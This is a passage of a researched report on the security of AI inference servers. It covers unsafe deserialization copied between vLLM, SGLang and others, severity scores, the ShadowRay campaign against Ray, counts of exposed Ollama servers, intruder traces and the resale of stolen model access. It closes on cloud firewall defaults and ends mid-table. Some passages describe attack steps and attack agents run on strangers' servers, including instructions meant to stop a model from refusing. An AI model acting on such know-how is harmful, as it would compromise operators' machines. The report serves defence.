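Many inference servers have the same flaw partly because their developers copied code from each other. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications with Meta's models, unpickled messages from an open ZeroMQ socket. According to Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, the company then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed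 from both vLLM and SGLang.

The developers fixed their programs in different ways. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack, while NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC. vLLM's developers replaced the old engine with one that uses msgpack and, according to the source code in *serial_utils*, accepts pickles only if the operator turns on a setting for "insecure serialization". At the time of Oligo's report, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had none.

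Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. But ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so the total is a poor measure of how many inference servers are at risk.

Another case became public in 2026 in KTransformers, a program for running large models. NVD's *CVE-2026-26210 Detail* describes a scheduler that, in balance_serve mode, listens on every network interface and unpickles any data it receives. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754 · Kvcache Ai · Transformers* (2026) advises updating to a version newer than 0.5.3. That may not be enough, because Debian's *CVE-2026-63767* describes what appears to be the same socket as vulnerable in versions up to 0.6.3 and fixed only in a later code change. It is unclear whether KTransformers' developers copied the pattern or arrived at it independently.

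### What the severity scores assume

The scores above come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates each score from a short list of properties called a vector. One property is where an attacker has to be. "Network" means anywhere that traffic can reach the port from, potentially across the internet, and "adjacent" means on the same local network or a similarly limited one.

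OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) covers CVE-2025-30165, the flaw in vLLM that Oligo traced into SGLang. Its vector differs from that of SGLang's broker in two properties:

| Property | vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Adjacent network | Any network |
| Privileges the attacker needs | Low | None |
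| Difficulty of the attack | Low | Low |
| Action by a user | None | None |
| Effect on secrecy, integrity and availability | High | High |
| Score | 8.0 | 9.8 |

CVSS 3.1 adds a flaw's scores for impact and ease of exploitation, then rounds up. Both flaws have an impact score of 5.87. SGLang's score for ease of exploitation is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, where the first 0.85 stands for "network". Replacing it with 0.62, the value for "adjacent", would lower the total from 9.8 to 8.8. The need for some privileges accounts for the rest of the difference between the two flaws' totals.

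vLLM's flaw scored lower because it was harder to exploit, not because its machines are in safer places. In vLLM's old engine, the secondary machines connected to the main machine and unpickled what it sent them. They didn't accept incoming connections, so an attacker had to take over the main machine first or redirect a secondary machine's traffic from within the same network segment. vLLM's developers decided not to fix the flaw because the old engine was already off by default and the fix would have been complicated. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version.

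SGLang's score of 9.8, on the other hand, assumes that the affected feature is on, that the attacker has a route to the port, and that no filter blocks the connection. Of the three conditions for reaching a port, the score reflects only whether the program listens on a suitable address. It is therefore 9.8 both when a firewall lets only B connect to port 30001 on A, so that an attacker must control B, and when the shared segment has no firewall, so that an attacker can use any of 253 other machines.

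The severity of CVE-2025-47277 depends on whether vLLM runs on an isolated network. OSV lists the flaw at 9.8, but Red Hat rated its impact "Moderate" because Red Hat products isolate that network by default. Both ratings are reasonable, but Red Hat's applies only to customers who keep that default.

Some differences between scores are unrelated to placement. OSV's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives SGLang's expert-parallel flaw 9.1 because its vector includes no effect on availability. This is odd, since an attacker who can run code can presumably also stop the server. The KTransformers flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists both 6.3 and 9.3 for Meta's original flaw.

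### Whose responsibility is it?

The developers of vLLM, PyTorch and Ray all say that these channels belong on an isolated network, which the operator has to provide. This is reasonable, because machines that serve a model together exchange data constantly, and checks take time. Ray's purpose is also to run other people's code. Its documentation warns that Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether this is an experiment or an attack. While reviewing zwang86's change, one of SGLang's developers similarly wrote that inference servers typically run on guarded networks in data centres, so the flaws were less severe than their descriptions suggested.

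Security researchers object that operators can't isolate a port they don't know is open. SGLang's broker ignored the address setting, and vLLM's cache transfer listened on interfaces that the operator had tried to exclude. Both behaviors are hard to defend by pointing to the documentation. A strict firewall would have blocked outsiders both times, but an operator who had chosen a private address had an obvious reason to think outsiders already couldn't connect.

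The speed argument is also weaker for some channels than for others. zwang86 found that the pickle filter added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which is negligible next to the milliseconds or seconds that a model needs to answer. The test covered only the filter, and an HMAC would add its own delay. Still, the result suggests that developers could add some checks to short control messages, even if checks would be too slow for the large amounts of data that move between GPUs.

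Isolation also depends on what else is inside the network. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container, which by default may be able to reach other machines on the local network. vLLM's developers warn that someone who manipulates the model through its input could use such code to attack torch.distributed ports without connecting to them directly.

### ShadowRay

The attacks on Ray are the best available evidence of whether operators follow the advice to isolate their clusters. Ray's dashboard accepts code over HTTP and runs it as a job. When researchers reported this and four other problems in 2023, Ray's developers replied in Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that these were bugs rather than vulnerabilities. They had fixed the other four by the end of November 2023 but left the job interface unchanged. OSV's entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is still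 marked as disputed.

Attackers were already using the open job interface in late 2023. Oligo made the attacks public in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. A second campaign, which Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe, used Ray's own functions at almost every stage:

1. The attackers sent jobs to many addresses on the internet. Each job made the server contact an address that the attackers were watching, which told them which servers would run their code.
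2. They submitted a job that listed all the machines in the victim's cluster.
3. They used Ray's scheduler to run their program on each of those machines.
4. The program mined cryptocurrency, using only about 60% of the processors so that the owner would be less likely to notice.

In the third step, the attackers moved laterally without another break-in. Once they could submit a job to one machine, the cluster accepted their jobs on every machine, as its developers had designed it to.

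Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, and the figure is not a count of victims. The description of a June 2026 conference talk published by the software security organisation OWASP (2026) reports that observed attacks have increased about tenfold. It also gives the same count of servers as in November, so that count probably isn't a new measurement.

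The attacks show that a warning in the documentation doesn't keep clusters off the internet. They are weaker evidence against defaults that listen on every network interface. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, advises operators to search their configuration files and container images for a setting that opens the dashboard on 0.0.0.0. This suggests that operators, or the people who prepare such files for them, often open the dashboard themselves. Doing so was so damaging because there was no authentication behind the open port.

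Even operators who kept Ray on loopback were not entirely safe. CVE-2025-62593 allowed a malicious website to send jobs to Ray on a visitor's computer through DNS rebinding, if the visitor used Firefox or Safari. Ray 2.52.0 fixed this in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and gave federal agencies three days to act. A token would have stopped the attack, because the website could not read or guess it.

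The same version introduced Ray's optional token check, which was off by default, and the security company VulnCheck registered that default as a separate flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* records that the CVE programme, which runs the public catalogue of flaws, withdrew the entry in December 2025. The programme's reasons were that the behaviour was not a vulnerability under Ray's own security model and that the entry conflicted with the one from 2023. At least in this case, a developer can keep an insecure default out of the catalogue by declaring the network to be the operator's responsibility. Anyscale now seems to be moving towards the researchers' position. In August 2026 Saglam wrote that the company was working to turn the token check on by default, though he gave no date.

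## How many inference servers can the whole internet reach, and what happens to them?

At any given time, anyone on the internet can probably connect to between 7,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers. Published figures range from 1,500 to more than 300,000, largely because researchers counted different things over different periods. The best-known counts all concern Ollama, and there is much less data on vLLM, SGLang and other inference servers.

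Strangers soon find exposed servers. Most only check which models a server has, but some use the models, add their own or look for passwords. In November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found signs of strangers on more than half of the open Ollama servers it identified.

### How a scan finds an inference server

IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a scanning company can try all of them. To find Ollama servers, it can proceed like this:

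1. The scanner tries to open a connection to a port at every address.
2. If a program accepts the connection, the scanner sends a harmless request and compares the reply with the typical replies ("fingerprints") of known programs.
3. If the reply looks like Ollama's, the scanner requests /api/tags, the list of models. A server that returns a list, even an empty one, takes requests from strangers.
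4. Some researchers also send a prompt to find out whether a model answers.

An open port doesn't identify the program using it, since any program can listen on any port. Port 8000 is the default for both vLLM and Triton, and many ordinary web programs use it too. Scanners that check only a program's default port also miss servers on other ports. The scanning company Censys checks all 65,535 ports, and its *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of Ollama servers were not on the default port, 11434. Some were on ordinary web ports such as 443. Others were on seemingly random ports or ones close to the default, such as 11435, and Censys suspects that their operators were trying to hide them.

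A matching reply can also come from a decoy. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an investigator connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to the internet and made it look like a powerful AI server running Ollama and four other AI programs.

Decoys can inflate a count considerably. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, more than half of them in a single Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts in that network offered 49 or more services, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. A real machine rarely offers 49 services, but a decoy might, to attract many kinds of attack. Censys therefore removed all hosts with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. The rule is rough, because a decoy that imitates only Ollama would still be counted.

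The security company Intruder searched by name instead. It looked through Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites need for encryption, for names that begin with "ai." or "llm." or are typical of popular AI programs. It found just over 2 million hosts. This method can find servers that share an address with other websites, but it misses servers without a certificate, which probably include most of those that somebody exposed by changing a single setting.

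These methods cover only the public internet. If machine A is on the corporate network and 2,254 machines can reach its port 8000, A won't appear in any of the counts. Decoys on the internet also record nothing about intruders already inside a company. Many more inference servers may be open to a whole office or data centre, but internet scans can't show how many.

### Why the Ollama counts differ

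SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama hosts during 293 days of scanning in 2025, the largest count with a published method. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports an April 2026 figure from Shodan, a search engine for machines on the internet. The most recent count is Rapid7's, from 10 November 2026, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

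| Ollama servers | Who counted | Period | What a server had to do to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | Appear as Ollama at least once |
| 21,100 | Censys | One day in September 2025 | Appear as Ollama |
| 10,600 | Censys | The same day | Also offer no more than 45 services |
| 1,500 | Censys | September 2025 | Also answer a prompt |
| Over 25,000 | A researcher using Shodan | April 2026 | Appear as Ollama in Shodan's index |
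| 7,675 | Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Show its list of models |

The 293-day period accounts for most of the gap between 175,108 and the other figures. SentinelLABS counted a host even if it appeared only briefly, and 36% of the hosts, about 63,000, appeared in only one observation. It may also have counted some machines several times, because internet providers often give a household a new IP address, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address then counts the same machine as a new host. A home computer whose address changes every week would be counted once in a one-day scan but about 42 times in 293 days.

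The SentinelLABS data fit the one-day counts quite well. About 13% of the hosts, or 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations each and together produced 76% of the 7.23 million observations. The scanner made about 24,700 observations a day. If it recorded each open host roughly once a day, about 25,000 hosts were open on an average day, which is close to the 21,100 that Censys found before it removed likely decoys. Even so, people often repeat the figure of 175,000 as though all these servers were open at once. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), for example, describes them as free computing power for attackers, although many had appeared only briefly.

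Differences in how Ollama servers are counted can hide a change in exposure from one year to the next. Censys halved its count by removing likely decoys, and a scan of port 11434 alone would have found fewer than 8,000 of the remaining 10,600. Rapid7's lower figure therefore doesn't show that exposure fell after September 2025. According to Ransomfeed's Italian summary, *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 also warned that such statistics should exclude likely decoys, so it may have filtered its results more strictly than Shodan does.

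To find out how many of the 10,600 servers strangers could use, Censys asked every model on them what its purpose and prompt were. Models on 1,122 servers answered both questions, 371 answered only the one about the prompt, and 76 only the one about the purpose, for a total of 1,569 servers, or about 15%. Censys couldn't tell whether the others had declined to answer or were too slow, so the number of usable servers may have been higher. A stranger may also be able to download or delete models on a server that never answers questions. The 10,600 is therefore the better measure of exposure, and the 1,569 is a lower limit on how many servers offered strangers free use of a model.

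ThaiCERT's warning about Bleeding Llama gave an estimate of over 300,000 servers, which is implausibly high for the number open at one time. It is about twelve times the Shodan count and exceeds even the number of hosts that SentinelLABS collected in 293 days. A count that large would have to cover a very long period, include other programs or accept weak signs of Ollama.

### Is the number growing?

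Early counts were much smaller. In 2024, Trend Micro found 80 exposed llama.cpp servers, 57 of which appeared to have no authentication. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that Cisco's security researchers found about 1,100 servers in a quick Shodan search. Exposure has very likely grown since then, but Trend Micro suspected that it had missed many servers, so part of the increase probably comes from better counting. The one-time counts since September 2025 (10,600, over 25,000 and 7,675) show no clear trend.

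The best evidence of growth concerns AI software in general. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that Censys found such software at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63% in nine months. The count covers 44 products, and many of them are not inference servers. The most common, on 113,926 hosts, is n8n, a task-automation program that people now also use to connect AI agents to other services.

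The second most common is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Its control panel first came out in January 2026, so it added nothing to the October total, but by 7 April Censys had counted 85,478 exposed panels. The number seems to have fallen since. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that n8n was more than twice as common as OpenClaw in the final count, which puts OpenClaw below 57,000. OpenClaw could still account for about half of the total increase. The 63% is good evidence that people are quickly putting AI software on the public internet, but weak evidence about inference servers in particular.

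Censys had given higher totals in a preview, which Underhill (2026) covered in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* on 23 July. In the preview, Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses in October and 294,000 nine months later, for 43 products. The final totals are 9% to 10% lower even though they cover one more product, so Censys must have removed addresses, changed its fingerprints or replaced some of the products. In August, it removed some hosts from a separate count of industrial control systems because they were probably not real devices. It may have done the same with the AI count, but its note mentions only the industrial systems. The growth rate hardly changed, from 61% in the preview to 63%.

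Other companies' counts differ even more. According to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services in September 2026, less than a seventh of Censys's total, and only 2% of them had a login over HTTP. Operators are probably more careful than the 2% suggests, because scans are likely to miss many protected servers. A server that asks for a password before it reveals anything is harder to recognise as AI software.

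### Where the servers are and how long they stay up

Many exposed Ollama servers are in homes and small offices. SentinelLABS sorted its hosts in two ways. By type of network, 56% were on the networks of fixed-line internet providers, including home internet providers. In a broader grouping, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom or residential networks. SentinelLABS considers both breakdowns accurate because the two methods define their categories differently. It could not classify 16% or 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and owners who can't be identified are hard to warn.

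In Censys's one-day count, the servers are instead concentrated at hosting companies such as Hetzner, Contabo and OVH. The length of the count probably explains this difference too. Home computers are often off and change addresses, so they add many hosts to a 293-day count but few to a one-day count. Rented servers usually stay on. SentinelLABS found that hosts at small cloud providers were especially persistent and often had a model running, while hosts on home and telecom networks stored more models but ran them less often.

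Rapid7 found the most open servers in Germany (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097). Hetzner and Contabo are both German, which may explain why Germany comes first. Censys notes that many hosting companies publish instructions for installing a language model on a rented machine.

SentinelLABS describes about 5,000 of the servers as both capable and reliable, which makes them the most useful to an intruder. On average, they were online 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models. But most exposed servers run fairly small models. About 87% of the running models that Censys found took up less than 10 GB, and only 0.35% took up more than 100 GB.

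SentinelLABS is most worried about tools. Nearly half of the hosts it studied reported that their models could use tools, for example to run code or operate other software. That figure probably overstates the danger, because a model only writes a request to use a tool, and the application that called the model decides whether to carry it out. A stranger who connects directly to the API port would have to supply the tools. The risk is greater if the open port belongs to a complete application with access to tools or internal documents, but a model's list of abilities doesn't show whether the port belongs to one.

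### Traces of strangers

If a stranger downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server, its name appears in the server's list of models, which anyone who can connect can read. Rapid7 read the lists on all 7,675 servers and sent no prompts. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), it found names that suggested someone other than the owner had been there. The numbers of servers in this table are from Cornelißen:

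| Trace in the list of models | Servers | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Marker names, some containing the server's own IP address | 3,091 | To record that the server obeys commands |
| Models from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | To make the server contact the stranger's machine |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 | The same |
| The names gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together | 1,190 | To give small models the names of expensive ones |
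| Encoded file paths, such as that of a password file | 55 | To read the file |

The numbers add up to 7,874, which means many servers must have had more than one kind of trace. The downloads are a test. If the server contacts the address the stranger gave it, the stranger learns that it accepts commands and can connect to the outside. Some of the markers that strangers left in June were still there in November, so the owners had either not noticed them or not cared.

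The names show that somebody gave the server a command, but not what happened next. The 55 servers with file paths are the most alarming because the paths pointed to passwords, environment variables, AWS account settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The method resembles Probllama, but Rapid7 doesn't know whether the servers ran versions with that flaw and has no evidence that anyone obtained the files.

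The 54.8% share could be too high or too low. Some of the servers may be decoys set up to collect such traces, and some owners may have created the suspicious names themselves, for example because an application requires a model called gpt-4o. But intruders can delete their entries, and a stranger who only uses the existing models leaves nothing in the list.

Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in, a stranger could probably use such a model at the owner's expense, but according to Ransomfeed, Rapid7 found no case in which this had succeeded. Listing a cloud model doesn't show that the owner has signed in, and Rapid7 couldn't test this without sending prompts.

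### What visitors send to decoys

Decoy servers record what visitors request, which a list of models can't show. Lenhard ran 14 decoys imitating Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many AI companies' models. In four weeks from late October 2026, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 different addresses were connecting every day.

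Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. Lenhard sorted the rest of the traffic by purpose, and some of it had little to do with AI:

| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Listing models, checking versions and similar | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looking for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on software the decoys didn't imitate | 6.4% | 1,427 |
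| Using a model | 5.8% | 630 |
| Changing models or settings | 0.7% | 342 |

The last group is small but includes the most dangerous requests. About 40 requests tried to create a model from a system file such as a list of passwords, and Rapid7 found matching file paths on real servers. Three senders tried to scan the network behind the decoy through Ollama's download function, an attack called server-side request forgery. Others tried to replace the model. Lenhard points out that attackers who control a model's answers could change the commands it sends to a developer's tools, and so get into the developer's machine.

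The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One of Lenhard's visitors sent the same arithmetic question 6,408 times. A widely reported figure from the monitoring company GreyNoise has the same problem. According to its *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs*, the company's Ollama decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, including two separate campaigns.

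In the first campaign, the senders tried to make servers contact an outside address, in part through Ollama's download function. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that they used a public testing service to receive these connections and were most active around Christmas. Security researchers use such services too, so some senders may not have been criminals. The second campaign looked for misconfigured proxies that would give access to commercial models. SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* puts 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in the twelve days from 28 December to 8 January. Most of them were probably attempts to build a list of targets rather than attacks.

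### Reselling access

Sysdig, the security company where Clark works, introduced the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for using stolen cloud passwords to run paid models at the victim's expense. It calculated that a victim could lose $46,000 a day in the worst case. People now also use the term for the misuse of exposed inference servers, where the owner pays for electricity and hardware instead of cloud services.

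Some of the people who find open servers seem to sell access to them. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe such an operation for the company Pillar Security, based on decoys that they ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* summarises how it worked:

1. A group of machines searched the internet for exposed AI servers.
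2. Machines linked to a website called silver.inc sent test requests to find out which of these servers worked.
3. The website sold access to models from more than 30 providers at reduced prices.

The discounts were 40% to 60%, according to mrdecentralize, in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a newsletter article with the same title.

Press reports overstate the size of this one operation. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days, and Cohen and Fogel state that these came from several attackers, but Techzine's headline attributes tens of thousands of attacks to a single campaign. The often repeated average of 972 attacks a day doesn't quite match these figures, since 35,000 sessions over 40 days average 875 a day.

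It is also unclear how much of the resold access comes from exposed servers. A decoy can record the search and the test requests but not a sale, so the evidence of resale depends on the link between the testing machines and the website. An ordinary Ollama server can't supply the commercial models of 30 providers, so the sellers would need open gateways such as LiteLLM, or other sources. Lenhard describes a market for discounted access to American models that relies on stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

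Anyone who buys or resells access has reason to check which model is answering, and many visitors to Lenhard's decoys did so. The most common test was a riddle about how many sheep remain in a barn. The numbers changed every time, so a decoy with a prepared answer would fail. Other visitors asked for the name of the underlying model and told it not to repeat the name they had used. Someone who sells access to GPT-4o could earn more by delivering a free model instead. That may help to explain why Rapid7 found small models under the names of expensive ones on 1,190 servers, though nobody has shown that this happened there.

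### Attack programs that use other people's models

Attackers can also use an open server to run AI agents that break into other systems. A commercial AI company can notice such use and close the account, but an exposed server usually has no accounts, usage limits or monitoring.

Clark describes a case from 12 June 2026 in which someone connected an automated attack program to an open Ollama server that Sysdig could observe. The program used the model to make decisions at each stage, such as identifying a target's software, choosing a known flaw, writing an attack and searching captured files for passwords. It sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct how it worked. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the program returned two days later.

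The server answered everyone, so the user did not have to exploit any flaw. The program requested three commercial models that Ollama doesn't have, including OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Clark concludes that the user had switched the program from a paid service to the free server.

There is no evidence that this program harmed anyone except the owner of the server. All of its targets had private addresses and included practice applications that the user had apparently set up for testing. The user also kept adding and rewriting stages, so the program was still in development. Clark acknowledges that it could have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission would still be illegal.

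Zenity's *Bring your own agent* describes three similar cases, which the company's decoys recorded in March 2026:

| Program | What the decoy received | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Strix, an agent for testing security | Instructions of 140,000 characters, followed by repeated commands to try again | A real French auction website |
| HexStrike AI, which lets a model control attack tools | Definitions of 150 tools | None |
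| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests, and test messages such as "hello" | None |

Only the first user gave the program a real target, and Zenity blocked the attempt before it was complete. The instructions claimed that the agent had full authorisation to test the website, but Zenity treats the case as an attack, and an authorised tester would have little reason to use a stranger's server. The third case involved LiteLLM rather than Ollama. Zenity had given its decoy a placeholder key from the software's examples, which protects a server no better than having no key, and the visitor tried that key.

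These cases show that people try to run attack agents on exposed servers, but not that the agents work well there. Besides the three commercial models, Sysdig's visitor requested four that anyone can download. Three of these have 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the running models that Censys found on exposed servers were not much larger. Small models are more useful for simple, high-volume work, such as writing spam or fraudulent emails, which SentinelLABS also lists among the risks.

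Some attackers have automated the takeover of servers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes intruders who exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected passwords and keys, set up ways to return, and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway is a more valuable target than a single Ollama server because, as Censys points out, it holds the keys for every AI company it forwards requests to. The number of LiteLLM gateways on the public internet nearly doubled in the nine months before Censys's preview.

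## How do cloud security groups open or close a port?

If someone starts vLLM in AWS's default network without choosing a listening address, the security group determines whether strangers can connect. Google Cloud uses VPC firewall rules for the same purpose, and Microsoft Azure uses network security groups. All three check where a connection comes from and which port it is for, but they combine rules differently and have different defaults. A port closed to the internet may still be open to every machine in the customer's cloud network.

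### How the providers evaluate rules

For the ports in this example, the protocol in an AWS rule is TCP. The source is often a range of addresses such as 10.0.0.0/24. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits must match, so /32 covers one IPv4 address, /24 covers 256, and 0.0.0.0/0 covers every IPv4 address. The source can also be another security group, and the rule then allows traffic from every machine assigned to that group.

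According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a group can contain only rules that allow traffic. A new group has no inbound rules, so it admits nobody. When a machine tries to open a connection to port 8000 on A, AWS proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It combines the rules of all the security groups attached to A into one set.
2. It looks for a rule that matches the connection's protocol, port and source.
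3. If it finds one, it lets the connection through. Otherwise it drops the traffic.

Since no rule can deny traffic, attaching another group to A can only let in more machines. Suppose A has a group that admits only one application server. If a colleague attaches an old test group that opens every port to everyone, the first group no longer limits who can reach A.

Google Cloud also has rules that deny traffic. The operator writes rules for a whole network, and each rule has a target, the set of machines it applies to. Each rule also has a priority from 0 to 65535. If several rules match a connection, the one with the lowest number applies, even if another is more specific. A deny rule for port 29500 at priority 1000 therefore has no effect if a rule at priority 900 allows all ports. If an allow rule and a deny rule have the same priority, the deny rule applies. Google blocks incoming connections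 that match no rule.

Leaving a field blank in a Google Cloud firewall rule makes the rule broader. If the source is blank, the rule applies to traffic from any IPv4 address. If the target is blank, it applies to every machine in the network, and if the protocol and port are blank, it applies to every protocol and port.

Azure also processes rules by priority and stops at the first match, according to Microsoft. An operator can attach one group to a subnet (a block of addresses within the cloud network) and another to a machine's network interface. Azure then checks the subnet's group first, and traffic gets through only if both groups allow it. If a colleague attaches an overly permissive group to A's interface, the port opens on AWS, but on Azure a strict subnet group still blocks the traffic.

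### Remembered connections

Security groups are stateful, which means the provider tracks the connections it has allowed and lets replies through automatically. So removing a rule doesn't necessarily disconnect someone who is already connected. On Azure and Google Cloud, rule changes affect only new connections.

According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, AWS usually doesn't track a connection if one rule admits everyone to the port and another allows all outgoing traffic. If the operator removes the inbound rule, AWS cuts the connection immediately. But if the inbound rule admitted only an office's IP addresses, AWS tracks the connection and keeps it open until it times out, so an intruder connected from one of those addresses could stay connected after the operator removes the rule.

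By default, an idle TCP connection times out after 350 seconds on AWS's newest generation of machines, and after 432,000 seconds (five days) on all earlier ones and on the P6e-GB200, a GPU machine from the newest generation. The timeout counts only idle time, so an intruder who occasionally sends data can stay connected for longer.

### Access lists for subnets

AWS has a second kind of filter, the network access control list (network ACL), which is easy to confuse with a security group. A network ACL applies to all machines in a subnet. Its rules can allow or deny traffic, and AWS checks them in numerical order until one matches. Network ACLs are stateless, so the operator has to allow replies separately.

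AWS applies a network access control list (ACL) only to traffic entering or leaving a subnet, according to AWS's *Control subnet traffic with network access control lists*. If an inference server and an intruder's machine are in the same subnet, the ACL doesn't affect traffic between them, and only security groups can stop it.

A network ACL is still useful as a backup. AWS's *Example* describes an operator who accidentally sets a security group to allow SSH, the usual protocol for remote login, from any address. If the ACL allows SSH only from the administrator's address, it still blocks everyone else. Blocking traffic with an ACL also breaks existing connections, so it is a quick way to disconnect an intruder who is connecting from outside the subnet.

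But this backup does nothing until somebody configures it. AWS's *Default network ACL for a VPC* lists rules that allow all traffic from every address. (A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a customer's own network within the cloud.)

### What the defaults allow

If an operator starts a machine on AWS without choosing a security group, AWS attaches the network's default group. According to AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs*, the group's only inbound rule allows all protocols and ports from machines in the same group. Machines on the internet therefore can't connect, but every other machine in the network that someone started without choosing a group can connect to every port. AWS recommends creating specific groups instead.

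Google's default network has a rule called default-allow-internal, which opens all TCP ports to the more than 8 million addresses from 10.128.0.0 to 10.255.255.255 (10.128.0.0/9). Google describes the rule as admitting other machines in the same network, but it checks only the address, so a machine in a connected office with an address in this range would probably get through too. The default network also lets the whole internet reach port 22, used for SSH, and port 3389, used for Remote Desktop, Microsoft's system for controlling a computer remotely.

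Each Azure network security group contains a rule called AllowVNetInBound, which allows all ports from "VirtualNetwork" to "VirtualNetwork". VirtualNetwork is a service tag, a name for a set of addresses that Microsoft maintains. It covers more than one virtual network. Microsoft's full definition, quoted in Journey of the Geek's blog post *VirtualNetwork Service Tag and Network Security Groups* (2022), includes peered networks (other cloud networks connected to this one) and connected networks on the customer's own premises. Operators can't delete the rule, but they can override it with one of higher priority.

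Microsoft's *Use network security groups to control network access* describes the tag even more broadly, as "all virtual network addresses anywhere in Azure". This would include other customers' networks if taken literally. The full definition is more credible because it lists only networks with some connection to the customer's own.

To see how much the defaults differ, suppose a company has 40 virtual machines in one network. It started 25 of them, including A and B, without choosing a security group. A second network with 30 machines is peered with the first, and an office with 2,000 staff machines connects to the first through a VPN, an encrypted link between networks. Neither the second network nor the office uses addresses in Google's default range. A listens on internal port 29500 at an address other machines can reach, and the company has added no rules.

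| Provider | Default that applies | Machines that can reach port 29500 on A |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The default group admits its own members | 25 |
| Google Cloud | The default network admits 10.128.0.0/9 | 40 |
| Azure | A network security group admits everything under the VirtualNetwork tag | 2,070 |

The count for each provider includes A itself. An internet scan would find port 29500 closed in all three cases. Yet on Azure, 2,000 office computers could connect to the port, although the developers of the software that uses it assume an isolated network.

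Microsoft's pages contradict each other about machines that have no network security group on either the interface or the subnet. Microsoft states in its explanation of how the groups work that Azure blocks all traffic to such a machine, but states in a training page, *Determine network security group effective rules*, that Azure allows all traffic through. The block probably applies only to traffic from the internet, because Microsoft describes it as a feature of its standard public addresses, so operators can't count on it to keep out other machines in the same virtual network.

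By default, all three providers also let machines open connections to any outside address. This helps attackers who use Ollama's own functions to send a model, or stolen memory, to a registry they control.

### Four sets of rules for the same machine

Suppose A and B are in the 40-machine network on AWS, with public addresses and a route to the internet. vLLM's API port listens on the wildcard address, and its two internal ports, 29500 and 14579, listen on A's private address. A also runs NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter on port 9400. All 2,000 staff machines in the company's office share its eight public addresses, 203.0.113.0/29, when they connect to the internet. The application that uses the model runs on one other machine.

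A and B have a single security group, which contains only the inbound rules in the first column:

| Inbound rules | Can reach port 8000 on A | Can reach ports 29500 and 14579 on A | Can reach port 9400 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ports from 0.0.0.0/0 | The whole internet | The whole internet | The whole internet |
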